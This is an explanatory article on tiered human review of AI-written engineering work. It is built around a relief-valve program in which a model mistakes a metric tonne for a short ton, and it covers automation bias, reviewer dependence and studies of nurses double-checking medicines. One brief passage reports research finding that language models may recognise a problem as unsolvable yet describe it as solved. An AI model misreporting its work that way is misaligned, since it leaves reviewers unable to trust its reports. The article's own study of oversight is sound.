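# Tiered Human Review of AI-Assisted Engineering Work

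## The three tiers of review and the terms they need

Tiered human review is a way of deciding how many people, and which people, must check engineering work before anyone relies on it. Up to three parties can check work produced by an AI model, such as code, calculations, drawings or analyses. The *primary operator* gives the model its task and is the first to decide whether to accept the output. The *second reviewer* is another person, usually in the same organisation, who checks the work before it goes into use. *External evaluation* is a check by an organisation other than the one that produced the work. Checking everything three times is slow and expensive, so most of the practical argument is about which work needs which check.

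The argument is pressing because AI multiplies the work that needs checking while reviewers' hours stay fixed. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* both report this increase in work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 software developers to estimate that AI coding tools had raised the number of code changes by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. The paper attributes the gap to human bottlenecks.

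### A wrong conversion in a relief-valve program

A pressure-relief valve opens when the pressure in a vessel climbs too high, letting fluid out before the vessel fails. To choose one, an engineer calculates the relief area, which is the size of the opening the fluid must pass through. For a given fluid, pressure and temperature, this area is proportional to the flow, so underestimating the flow by 10% makes the calculated area 10% too small. Justin Phillips, writing for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2016), warns that an undersized valve can let the pressure exceed the equipment's allowable limit and lead to a loss of containment.

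Suppose an American engineering firm maintains a program that does this calculation from flows in pounds per hour. A European client wants to enter metric figures, so an engineer asks an AI model to add kilograms per hour and tonnes per hour. The model writes the code, a set of tests and a short summary. It converts kilograms correctly, but it treats a tonne as 2,000 pounds, which is the American short ton. A metric tonne is about 2,205 pounds, so any flow entered in tonnes, and the relief area calculated from it, comes out 9% low.

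Valves come in fixed sizes, which often hides the mistake. Suppose a vessel needs 1.35 square inches, but the program reports 1.22. The user picks a standard "J" valve, with an effective area of 1.287, which looks big enough but is too small. If the vessel needed 1.10 square inches, the program would report 1.00, and the J valve would still be the right choice. Real sizing software also has conversions that work for most inputs but fail for some. LMNO Engineering, which publishes a relief-valve calculator, converts one unit of viscosity with a fixed factor and warns users that the factor is not valid for readings below 100.

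The primary operator sees more of this change than anyone else. She has her request, the model's replies, the versions she threw away and the finished code, and she can run the program as often as she likes. She can accept the change, repair it or start again. Here she enters a flow in kilograms, gets the same area as for the equivalent in pounds, sees that every test passes, and accepts. But the model also wrote the tests, and the test for tonnes expects 2,000. She cannot know what her framing of the task left out. She had kilograms in mind, and the passing tests gave her no reason to think about anything else. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine did not flag.

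Her colleague, the second reviewer, gets the changed lines, the summary and the test results. He can approve the change, ask for corrections or, in many software teams, block it. He has not spent the morning watching the program work, so he may think to look up the tonne or do one case by hand. He does not know what the operator tried or why she stopped unless she tells him. He also cannot easily tell whether they share a mistaken belief. If both trained in American plants, 2,000 pounds to the tonne may look right to both. That would be a *shared error*, a defect that two reviewers miss for the same reason. Shared errors make the second check less useful than the second reviewer's individual record would suggest. He may also be short of time. Salesforce's *Scaling Code Reviews* describes how a surge in AI-generated code weakened what the company calls its second-pair-of-eyes guarantee and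 let vulnerabilities through, even though the reviewers were not negligent.

If the client hires an inspection company to check the program, the inspectors see the released version, its specification and whatever records the firm hands over. They probably never see this change separately from the rest of the program. But they can size a vessel with their own software and compare the results, and the 9% gap will appear in the first case they enter in tonnes. They can report the fault and withhold their approval, but whether that stops the release depends on the contract or the law. They cannot know what the firm will change next month, or how closely their test cases resemble the vessels that users will bring.

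Some evidence suggests that outsiders find problems insiders miss. In its guidance on software assurance, NASA reports that its independent checkers found problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station well into operations, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both. It credits new tools and perspectives. However, the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* reports the US Air Force as saying that the further a checking team sits from the developers, the longer its findings take to reach them.

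*Independence* is the degree to which a reviewer's judgement is free of the author's reasoning, management, interests and tools. It depends on more than whether the reviewer works for the same company. The National Academies committee describes four arrangements, from an outside team with its own budget and reporting line to a team that works beside the developers, shares their checklists and answers to the same managers. An organisation can also gain some independence through *blind review*, withholding specified information from the reviewer, such as the author's conclusion or whether an AI produced the work. If the second reviewer in the example sizes a vessel himself before he sees the program's answer, that answer cannot influence his.

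A named reviewer may still achieve very little. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists four reasons: the reviewer sees too little, arrives too late, has no practical way to check the work, or lacks the authority to stop it.

### Verification and validation

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after a units error. The spacecraft fired small thrusters during its journey to shed momentum from its reaction wheels, and ground software calculated how each firing changed its path. The specification required results in newton-seconds, but the software produced them in pound-seconds, so the navigators underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of 4.45. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the spacecraft was about 170 kilometres lower than planned when it reached Mars. Later calculations put its closest approach at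 57 kilometres, below the 80 kilometres that the team had thought was the lowest survivable altitude.

The specification was correct, and the software on board the spacecraft followed it. The board found that the developers of the ground software had not properly used the specification in testing. End-to-end tests did not appear to have taken place, and the board could not establish that anyone had independently checked the ground software. The navigators noticed odd data in April 1999, within about a week of starting to use the files, but they pursued it by e-mail and not through the project's formal system for reporting problems.

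This was a failure of *verification*, which NASA's systems engineering guidance defines as proof that a product complies with its requirements. *Validation* shows that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the difference as two questions, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats: "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?"

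If the valve program's specification defines a tonne as 1,000 kilograms, anyone who compares the code with it can find the fault. But if the specification uses only the word "tons", 2,000 pounds is a fair reading, so the code complies and the European client still gets an undersized valve. To find the fault in that case, someone has to ask what the client's instruments record.

Validation faults in this field can be much larger than a wrong conversion factor. Before sizing a valve, the engineer must list the events that could cause overpressure. Phillips observes in the AIChE article that mistakes in the list are conceptual and easy to overlook, while sizing mistakes are easier to spot because they are quantitative. In one of his examples, a pump handles hot fluid in a system with a pressure limit of 225 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric). If the outlet is blocked during normal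 hot running, the pump can reach 211 psig, which is within the limit. During a cold start the fluid is denser, and the same pump reaches 248 psig. If the specification covers only hot running, even a flawless program will show that a blocked outlet needs no relief.

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) points out that an automatic checker can be sound relative to a formal specification even when the specification omits part of what people needed. Approving the specification does not close this gap, because approval is a recorded act, not proof that the specification captures those needs. Adding reviewers who all work from the same document therefore helps verification a good deal but validation only a little. The National Academies committee noted that software practitioners no longer try to separate the two activities. That may be harmless within a single team, but anyone deciding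 whether to add another reviewer needs to know which of the two is missing.

### Catch rates and escaped defects

In this invented example, the firm's engineers take in 1,000 AI-written changes a month, 30 of which contain a serious defect. A reviewer's *catch rate* is the share of the defects present that the reviewer finds. The primary operators have a catch rate of 60%, so they find 18 of the defective changes, repair them and resubmit them. If the repairs are sound, 12 of the month's 1,000 changes are still defective, which lowers the defect rate from 3% to 1.2%.

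An *escaped defect* is one that passes every check and reaches use. If the firm has no second reviewer, all 12 escape. An operator has approved all 1,000 changes, including the 12, but as Tan observes, a record that a human accepted something does not establish that it is correct.

The firm doesn't know that its reviewers missed 12 defects. Its records show only the 18 repairs, and they would look the same whether there had been 20 defects or 200. To calculate a catch rate, the firm has to find out what its reviewers missed by planting known defects, having someone recheck a sample, or waiting for failures in use. Waiting works poorly for relief valves. Another AIChE article points out that a relief system might never operate but must work every time a plant needs it, so an undersized valve can go unnoticed for years.

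Checking also produces *false alarms*, which are pieces of sound work that a reviewer or an automatic rule flags as suspect. Sound changes outnumber defective ones by 970 to 30, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many of them. If the operators wrongly suspected one sound change in 50, they would have about 19 false alarms to clear up, as well as the 18 real defects they found.

### Reviewing the work and evaluating the model

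Reviewing a change is different from evaluating the AI system that wrote it. An evaluation might establish that 97% of the system's changes at this firm are free of serious defects. The firm could use that figure to choose between models or to decide how much checking to pay for, but not to find the 30 changes with serious defects among the 1,000.

A better model may make its remaining errors harder to find. Dan Reynolds, who leads AI work at the engineering firm Walter P Moore, told the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) that he would be no more comfortable letting a model run a design alone if it were right 98% of the time, because the other 2% would be harder to identify. In the same article, Alastair MacGregor of the engineering firm WSP points to the engineer's duty to stamp the drawings and take responsible charge of the design. The engineer has that responsibility for each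 piece of work, however reliable the tool has been in the past.

Benchmark scores are even further removed from the single change. Bhati (2026) argues in *Beyond Code Generation* that a high score does not show that software is ready for release, because a benchmark usually starts from a well-formed task and ends when a hidden set of tests passes. A company starts with incomplete requirements and must then deploy and maintain the software. Benchmarks can also be faulty. Bhati cites an OpenAI audit of 138 tasks that one leading model had not consistently solved in a well-known coding benchmark; 59.4% of them had material faults in the tests or the problem description.

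Tan proposes asking, for each unit of work, how AI takes part, what evidence that requires and what happens when the evidence falls short, instead of asking whether AI is trustworthy in general. To test this, Tan divided the structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam of an aircraft wing, into 17 units. An AI-written program for the spar's geometry passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. The stress calculations, which Tan left to established software, gave favourable figures, but there was too little evidence that a finer calculation would give the same answer. Tan therefore referred those results to engineering judgement instead of counting them as a pass, and a score for the AI model would not have affected that decision.

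In tiered review, "external evaluation" means an outside check on the work. The phrase can mislead because AI companies use it for outside tests of a model.

### Levels, and the many names for them

The *level of review* is the number of tiers a piece of work must pass before use. An *escalation trigger* is a condition, fixed in advance, that moves work to a stricter level. For example, the valve firm might require a second reviewer for any change to a conversion factor, however small the change and however confident the operator.

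Such arrangements are common, but no single standard defines them under one name. Banks call the two-person version "maker–checker" or "four eyes". *Tier* can also refer to how closely a human supervises the AI agent, as it does in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a three-tier scheme for regulated industries. In Tier 1, the agent halts until a person approves its approach, and a person also authorises deployment. In Tier 2, the agent writes and tests the code alone, and a person approves deployment. Tier 3 is automatic, with monitoring afterwards, and people deal only with exceptions. This scheme gives its strictest tier the lowest number, whereas the European structural design code gives the strictest of its three checking levels the highest, so "stricter" and "lighter" are clearer than numbers.

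## What the primary operator can check

The primary operator knows the work best. In the relief-valve example, she knows why the client wants metric units, she remembers what she asked for, and she can run another case through the program in seconds. If she had entered one tonne per hour and then 1,000 kilograms per hour, she would have got two different relief areas for the same flow.

But she was unlikely to think of that test. She had kilograms in mind, and after a morning on the task she wanted to finish. The code was also tidy and the summary confidently worded. Studies of people checking AI output suggest that an operator's access to the program helps only if she uses it, and that careful reading catches fewer errors than people think.

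### Rerunning the work

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps people to find out whether the AI was right. Participants answered puzzles in physics, probability and logic, then discussed some of them with an AI assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant with a record of wrong answers persuaded them 21% of the time, and one with a record of right answers persuaded them 67% of the time. Without that feedback, the rates were 48% for the unreliable assistant and 38% for the reliable one, so people could no longer tell them apart. The puzzles were not engineering problems, but an operator who only reads the model's output gets no more feedback than the participants who weren't shown the correct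 answers.

Output that runs without an error message can still be wrong. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports how well language models write simulations of mechanical systems. On average, the eight best open-weight models (those that anyone can download) produced no solution for 9.9% of tasks. For another 17.1%, they produced a simulation that ran but contained physical errors that were hard to detect. An operator who checks only that the simulation runs would miss these errors.

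A better test is a case whose answer she already has from a hand calculation or an earlier project. If the AI's answer differs from hers, she should investigate both, because hers may also be wrong. On part of the benchmark in the same research, the best proprietary model exposed roughly as many human errors in the tasks and reference solutions as it made itself.

People tend to leave this kind of test until late. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study of 22 professional analysts checking AI-generated data analyses. They started by checking what the tool had done, and only asked whether the result made sense once something looked off. Nothing looked off in the valve program. According to the same paper, people also rely on AI more when checking takes more effort, so a firm has good reason to keep solved cases ready to run.

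The primary operator can't confirm that a problem was solved from the model's summary alone. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that models may recognise that a problem has no solution and still describe it as solved.

### How often people accept wrong answers

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the older research on automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found the bias in both beginners and experts, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it.

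*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

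A 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, used real AI advice with planted mistakes. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians whose advice contained errors in three cases scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free advice. Both groups had AI, so the gap measures the harm of bad advice relative to good advice and does not show that the physicians would have done better alone.

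Engineers face a version of this problem when a model writes both the code and the checks on it. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are short statements that a program's output must satisfy. Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident either way. One function returned the items two lists had in common, without repeats. The faulty assertion kept repeats from the first list, so it would have rejected some correct results. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion noticed the fault.

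Programming experience did not predict accuracy in this experiment, and the AI-written explanations gave no overall benefit. Explanations that left out one of the assertion's conditions lowered accuracy compared with exact explanations, and made people more confident than no explanation did. The researchers set out to study explanations and noticed the gap between correct and incorrect assertions afterwards, so that finding needs to be tested again. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old models. Newer models would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may be no easier for people to spot.

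In a smaller study in the same paper, ten programmers thought aloud as they judged assertions. They had usually worked through a counterexample when they judged an assertion to be wrong, and they were wrong 7 times out of 12 when they relied on intuition. This suggests that the operator should ask which input would make a test fail before asking whether the test looks right.

Few users seem to check this thoroughly. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people about AI-assisted software development, 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. All but one respondent said they had at some point accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who read the code carefully reported this less often, although the survey relies on people's own accounts.

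Some people make the opposite mistake and trust AI-written code too little. In the experiment in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), 125 students and professionals chose between fixes for security flaws. They tended to abandon their first choice if they learned that a language model had written it, whatever its technical merit. However, in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) studied 447 Microsoft engineers, almost all of whom used AI to write code, and found that a label disclosing AI use did not change their ratings of identical code. An operator who works with a model every day is probably more like the Microsoft engineers, so too much trust is the more likely mistake.

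### Answering before the model does

One remedy is for the operator to commit to her own answer before she sees the model's. The best-known test of this idea is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Its 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI that was correct 75% of the time suggested answers and explained them.

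When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no AI. The researchers also tested three *cognitive forcing* designs, meant to make people think before accepting a suggestion. Participants had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. Across the three designs, the figure rose to 27%, still far below that of people with no AI.

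The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment supports forcing in general more than answering first in particular. Forcing made no significant difference to accuracy across all the questions, including those the AI got right. Participants also liked an interface less when it led to better performance on the AI's mistakes. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another study, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

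Giving an independent first answer can also make people stubborn. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten sets of human decisions in fields such as medical diagnosis and misinformation detection. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, people kept their answer in 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong, but switched in only 34% of the cases where it was right. Since the AI was right 77% of the time overall, this stubbornness caused many errors.

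An engineer can often avoid this trade-off. The participants in these experiments had to choose between two answers, but she can find out why two calculations differ. If she writes down a rough relief area for one metric case and the program's figure is 9% lower, she can trace the difference to the conversion factor. Her estimate must be accurate enough to expose the fault, however, and a guess to the nearest 20% would not be.

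Warnings may also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians AI advice that was wrong in half the cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The lights can mislead if the models share an error.

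Asking an AI to review the work may not help the operator find serious problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time.

### Choosing a check for each part of the work

All these methods depend on the operator's vigilance, which varies. Tan proposes deciding in advance what must happen before each part of the work can go forward. An engineer first divides the workflow into units small enough that one kind of check suits the whole unit. For each unit, she writes down the requirement and, where possible, a *formal criterion*, a yes-or-no test meant to capture a stated part of that requirement.

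She then answers a series of questions in a fixed order:

1. Does established software already do this job, with AI adding nothing worthwhile? If so, keep the software.
2. If not, can AI contribute usefully, and does the organisation permit it? If not, people do the unit without AI.
3. May the AI's product itself become the finished item? If not, AI may only advise, and an authorised person does the work.
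4. If it may, is there a sound automatic checker for an approved criterion? If so, use it. If there is only a threshold calibrated on past cases, use that. If there is neither, an authorised person must accept or reject the product.

Only checkers that already exist count. The engineer also records what will happen if the work fails its check, such as trying again or doing the work manually.

| Arrangement | What the arrangement establishes | Units in Tan's wing-spar case |
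|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check | The AI's product meets the written criterion | 1 |
| Statistically calibrated admission | Errors among accepted items stay below a stated rate, at a stated confidence | 0 |
| Human judgement with AI advice | An authorised person made the decision | 6 |
| Human adjudication of an AI product | An authorised person accepted the product | 4 |
| Established tool | The usual software produced the result | 6 |
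| No AI | No AI product contributed | 0 |

A deterministic check gives a firm guarantee about a criterion that may be narrow. Human adjudication can cover questions that no criterion captures, but it guarantees only that the right person made the decision. The table is therefore not a ranking. In the valve program, an automatic checker could compare every conversion factor with an approved table, but a person would still have to judge which events might overpressure a vessel.

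### The wing spar

Tan tried the framework on a tapered aluminium wing spar, fixed at one end and loaded at the other. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the program that generates the spar's geometry. It worked from a fixed prompt, without access to the checker or the engineer's reference version. The checker ran the program, reopened the resulting file and measured features such as holes, stiffeners and outlines. Tan had first tested the checker on 32 cases, including deliberately altered programs that it had to reject.

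After the program passed its 23 checks, Tan judged separately whether the geometry suited the analysis, because the checker measured only the properties on its list.

The stress results were harder to accept. Finite-element software divides a structure into small pieces and calculates the stress in each. To check whether the pieces are small enough, engineers repeat the calculation with a finer mesh. If the stress hardly changes, the result has *converged*. Before the run, Tan set the largest acceptable change in stress at 5%.

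On the finest mesh, the stress in the spar's flange was 246.5 megapascals, about 53% of the allowable 469. The next coarser mesh had given 182.6, a difference of 25.9%, so an even finer mesh might raise the figure and reduce the margin. The stress in the stiffeners changed by 16.4%. The evaluation software therefore returned "not converged" for all the stress criteria, and Tan referred them to engineering judgement. The buckling results did converge and were well above the required minimum, so they passed.

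After recording these verdicts, Tan looked at only the middle of the flange and found that the stress there had changed by about 0.2%. Tan treated this as a clue that the problem was at the ends of the spar and left the verdicts unchanged, though an operator who wanted to finish would have been tempted to use the 0.2% figure.

This was one run of one workflow, so it provides little evidence of how often the model would succeed. Tan wrote the framework, approved the criteria and made the engineering judgements. Without a manual version for comparison, the case cannot show that the method saves time or catches more defects, but it does show that a rule written beforehand can stop a favourable number from counting as a pass.

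### When the criterion misses part of the requirement

The run also exposed a fault in Tan's stress criterion. Tan had expected an unreliable peak where the spar was clamped and had excluded that area from the measurement. The highest remaining stress was at the opposite end, where the load entered, and the criterion did not account for it. Because of the convergence rule, this omission led to a request for judgement, but in other cases an omission can let bad work pass the check.

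A checker is *sound* if everything it accepts meets the criterion. Testing, and sometimes mathematical proof, can support the claim that a checker is sound. People have to judge whether the criterion captures a requirement written in ordinary language, because proof generally cannot settle that. For example, if the valve firm's approved table lists a tonne as 2,000 pounds, even a sound checker will accept the faulty code.

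Tan gives a formula for the cost of this gap. Suppose a sound checker accepts a share *p* of the AI's work. Let *q* be the share of those accepted items that the old process would have got wrong, and *g* the share that meets the criterion but not the requirement. The proportion of correct work then changes by

*p* × (*q* − *g*).

For example, suppose the checker accepts 80% of items, and the old process would have got 5% of those wrong. If 2% of the accepted items fail the real requirement, the new process produces 2.4 percentage points more correct work. If 7% fail, it produces 1.6 points less, even though the checker has applied its criterion correctly every time. The formula assumes a steady stream of similar work and that rejected items turn out as well as they would have under the old process. In practice, *g* is hard to estimate because it requires checking accepted work against the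 requirement in some other way.

Automatic checks can also narrow what people look at. If the operator reviews only a list of items the checker does not cover, anything missing from both her list and the checker's goes unchecked. She therefore needs to compare both lists with the original requirement, preferably before she sees the output.

### The engineer's responsibility

Many engineering documents need the signature or stamp of a licensed engineer. In the United States, that engineer must be in *responsible charge*, which broadly means directly controlling and personally supervising the work. The engineer keeps this duty when AI is used to prepare a drawing. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) argues that AI tools cannot be moral or legal agents, and that an engineer is accountable for the objectives, assumptions, intermediate decisions and validation as well as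 the final output. On that view, checking a finished calculation for mistakes is only part of the engineer's job.

Checking AI-generated work takes time. In the ASCE article on AI risks, Alastair MacGregor of WSP asks whether engineers feel that such work is really theirs, and says that firms must give them time to digest it. Niknaz Aftahi, who runs a platform for building-design software, says in the same article that clients are asking for cheaper contracts because of AI tools. If a firm prices a job as though the model had removed the need for checking, the engineer who stamps the work is still responsible for it but has less time to check it.

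These are the views of practitioners and academics. They do not set a minimum amount of checking that would satisfy a licensing board.

### What to hand on

The operator should write down what she knows that the second reviewer cannot recover from the finished work, starting with the requirement in its original wording and any criterion she used in its place. If the client wrote "tonnes" and she asked the model for "tons", the reviewer needs to see both words.

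The reviewer should be able to rerun the evidence, which should include the inputs, the results and the version of the work tested. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* ties a test result to one version of the work, one version of the test and the environment in which it ran. If the model changes the code after the tests pass, the earlier pass no longer counts. The book also distinguishes whether a test ran properly from whether it can tell good work from bad, so the operator should also record who or what wrote each test.

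The operator should list the checks she skipped as well as the ones she did. For the valve program, she might write, "I compared kilograms with pounds for one flow. I did not size a vessel in tonnes. The model wrote all the tests." This would lead the second reviewer almost directly to the fault.

Doubts are the hardest part to collect. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, even though the advice was usually wrong. Without a reward for accuracy, people with AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right. Paying them to be accurate partly corrected this. A firm that wants to hear about doubts should therefore ask for them on every handover and make sure that admitting one does not cause the operator to miss a deadline.

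## What a second reviewer adds

After the primary operators at the valve firm have finished checking, 12 of the month's 1,000 changes still contain a serious defect. Suppose the firm now gives every change to a second reviewer who is as good as the operators and would find 60% of defects when working alone. The second reviewers will probably miss more of the 12 than the five or so that a 60% rate would leave, because these defects have already got past one competent engineer, and whatever hid them from the first reviewer may hide them from the second.

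### The chance that both miss a defect

A defect escapes two checks only if the first reviewer misses it and the second then misses it as well:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

At the valve firm, the first factor is 0.4. The second is a *conditional* miss rate, which can't be determined from a reviewer's solo record. If the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, this rate equals the solo miss rate, so both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of defects, or 4.8 of the original 30. If the second reviewer overlooks everything the first overlooked, all 12 of those defects escape and the second review the firm paid for adds nothing.

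The best-known formulas for the cases in between come from nuclear power. In the early 1980s, Swain and Guttmann wrote a handbook on human error in nuclear plants for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In a 1980 draft, they call it "most unusual" for a checker's errors to be fully independent of the worker's. They set three levels of dependence between the two extremes. In the table, *N* is the second reviewer's solo miss rate.

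| Dependence | Conditional miss rate | With *N* = 0.4 | Defects that escape, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.40 | 4.8 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.43 | 5.2 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.49 | 5.8 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.70 | 8.4 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 12 |

Each formula is a weighted average of *N* and 1. The weight on 1 is 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. The handbook has no fixed rule for choosing a level, but it advises analysts to assume more dependence when two tasks are close together in time, place or function, and when the two people have similar training, status and responsibilities. If in doubt, the analyst chooses the higher level.

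The weights are judgements. The draft explains that the team first tried weights of about a quarter, a half and three quarters, but dropped them because even low dependence then gave results too far from independence. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that the weights never had a documented basis. The handbook recommended revising them as data came in, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. The valve firm can therefore use the table to see what follows from an assumption about dependence, but not to find out which row applies to it.

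A firm can gain more from reducing dependence than from finding a better reviewer. Suppose dependence is high and the firm replaces its second reviewer with one who misses only 10% of defects when working alone. The conditional miss rate falls from 0.70 to 0.55, and 6.6 defects still escape. With no dependence, the original second reviewer would have let through only 4.8.

### Shared errors between people who never speak

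Two reviewers who work separately can still miss the same defects, because some defects are harder to see than others. Suppose half of all defects are easy, and any reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard, and any reviewer misses 70%. Each reviewer's overall miss rate is 40%, as before. But 1% of the easy defects (0.1 × 0.1) and 49% of the hard ones (0.7 × 0.7) get past both reviewers, which averages 25% of all defects. Multiplying the overall miss rates (0.4 × 0.4) would give only 16%, so 7.5 of the 30 defects escape instead of 4.8.

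If *p* is the chance that a reviewer misses a given defect, the share that both miss is the square of the average *p* plus the variance of *p* across defects. Here, that is 0.16 + 0.09. The variance is zero only if every defect is equally hard to find. Separating the reviewers does not change the variance, but giving them different ways to look for defects can, because a defect that is hard to see when reading the code may be obvious when running it.

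A firm can measure its own dependence by planting defects. Yang and Park rearrange the handbook's formulas to give the weight as

*a* = (*m*/*w* − *N*) / (1 − *N*),

where *w* is the number of defects the first reviewer missed and *m* is the number that both missed. Suppose the valve firm plants 50 defects, the operators miss 20, and the second reviewers miss 11 of those 20. With *N* = 0.4, the weight is (0.55 − 0.4)/0.6, or 25%, which lies between moderate and high. The firm has to measure *N* separately, on work that no one else has filtered. With so few defects the estimate is also rough, since one more miss would raise it by about eight percentage points.

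Yang and Park tried this on students operating a simplified nuclear plant simulator. For eight pairs of actions, the weight ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each figure comes from only 12 to 16 trials, and both actions in every pair listed failed together at least once, which pushes the figures up. The same student also performed both actions, so the results are weak evidence about a colleague's check. They suggest that one standard level of dependence would fit few real pairs of tasks.

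### Double-checking children's medicines

For decades, hospitals have relied on two nurses to verify the dose of certain medicines before giving them. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, traces the practice to the United States in the 1960s, when it grew out of the engineering principle of redundancy, and observes that nobody had tested whether it reduced errors on real wards.

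Westbrook's team followed 298 nurses in a Sydney children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. For 3,563 of the doses, hospital policy required an independent double-check, in which the nurses told each other nothing about the medicine beforehand. The observers saw an independent check for only 36 of those doses (1%). For 92.5%, the second check was *primed*, meaning the first nurse shared something, such as the name of the drug, that could influence the second nurse. The remaining doses had an incomplete check or none.

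A researcher who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared what the nurses gave with the patients' records. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. The second group had only 231 doses, so the comparison is imprecise and compatible with anything from a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error to a modest increase. The finding about independence is much firmer. The hospital had a detailed policy with a flow chart, and the nurses carried out nearly all the checks it required, but almost none were independent.

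For the other 1,577 doses, a double-check was optional, and nurses chose one about a quarter of the time. The double-checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for those that one nurse checked alone, and the difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and wards. A nurse who asks for a second look may have a particular doubt, which would give the colleague something to check. The study cannot confirm this explanation, but it fits the finding that less experienced nurses asked more often.

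The team then tested independent checks directly in a simulation trial in which 82 nurses prepared medicines with planted errors, sometimes alone and sometimes in pairs. Nurses working alone found 66% of the errors and pairs found 78%. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, a pair should have found 89%. Putting the trial's figures into Yang and Park's formula gives a weight of about 49%, almost exactly the handbook's value for "high" dependence, even though the pairs had followed the rules on independence.

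Shared blind spots may not explain all of that. Westbrook reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when they worked in pairs, and attributes this to *social loafing*, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. Among nurses with at least five years' experience, however, pairs found 83% of errors and individuals 63%. Among less experienced nurses, pairs found 67% and individuals 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. The handbook's formulas cannot describe a pair that does worse than one person, because they assume that the first person checks just as carefully when someone else will check too. The valve firm should therefore measure its operators' catch rate with second review in place. If operators check less carefully because a colleague will review the change later, more than 12 defects will reach him.

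Other hospital studies do not settle whether double-checking works. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies, only three of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses complied. None of the 13 examined harm to patients.

Westbrook concludes that hospitals should stop requiring double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one. Westbrook cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory double-checks for high-risk medicines and found no increase in errors, length of stay or deaths among 4,417 children monitored over 40 months. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, another systematic review, instead recommends making the checks properly independent by having the second nurse work from the original order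 and look at the first nurse's check only after finishing. Nurses in Westbrook's trial said this was not feasible on a busy ward.

An engineering firm can follow that advice more easily than a hospital, because work on a relief valve can usually wait an hour and a child in pain can't. A reviewer can use that time to size one vessel from the client's request before opening the operator's summary. If the firm doesn't give the reviewer that hour, the hospital evidence suggests that a signature from a second person who has just heard the answer adds very little.

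### What code reviewers find

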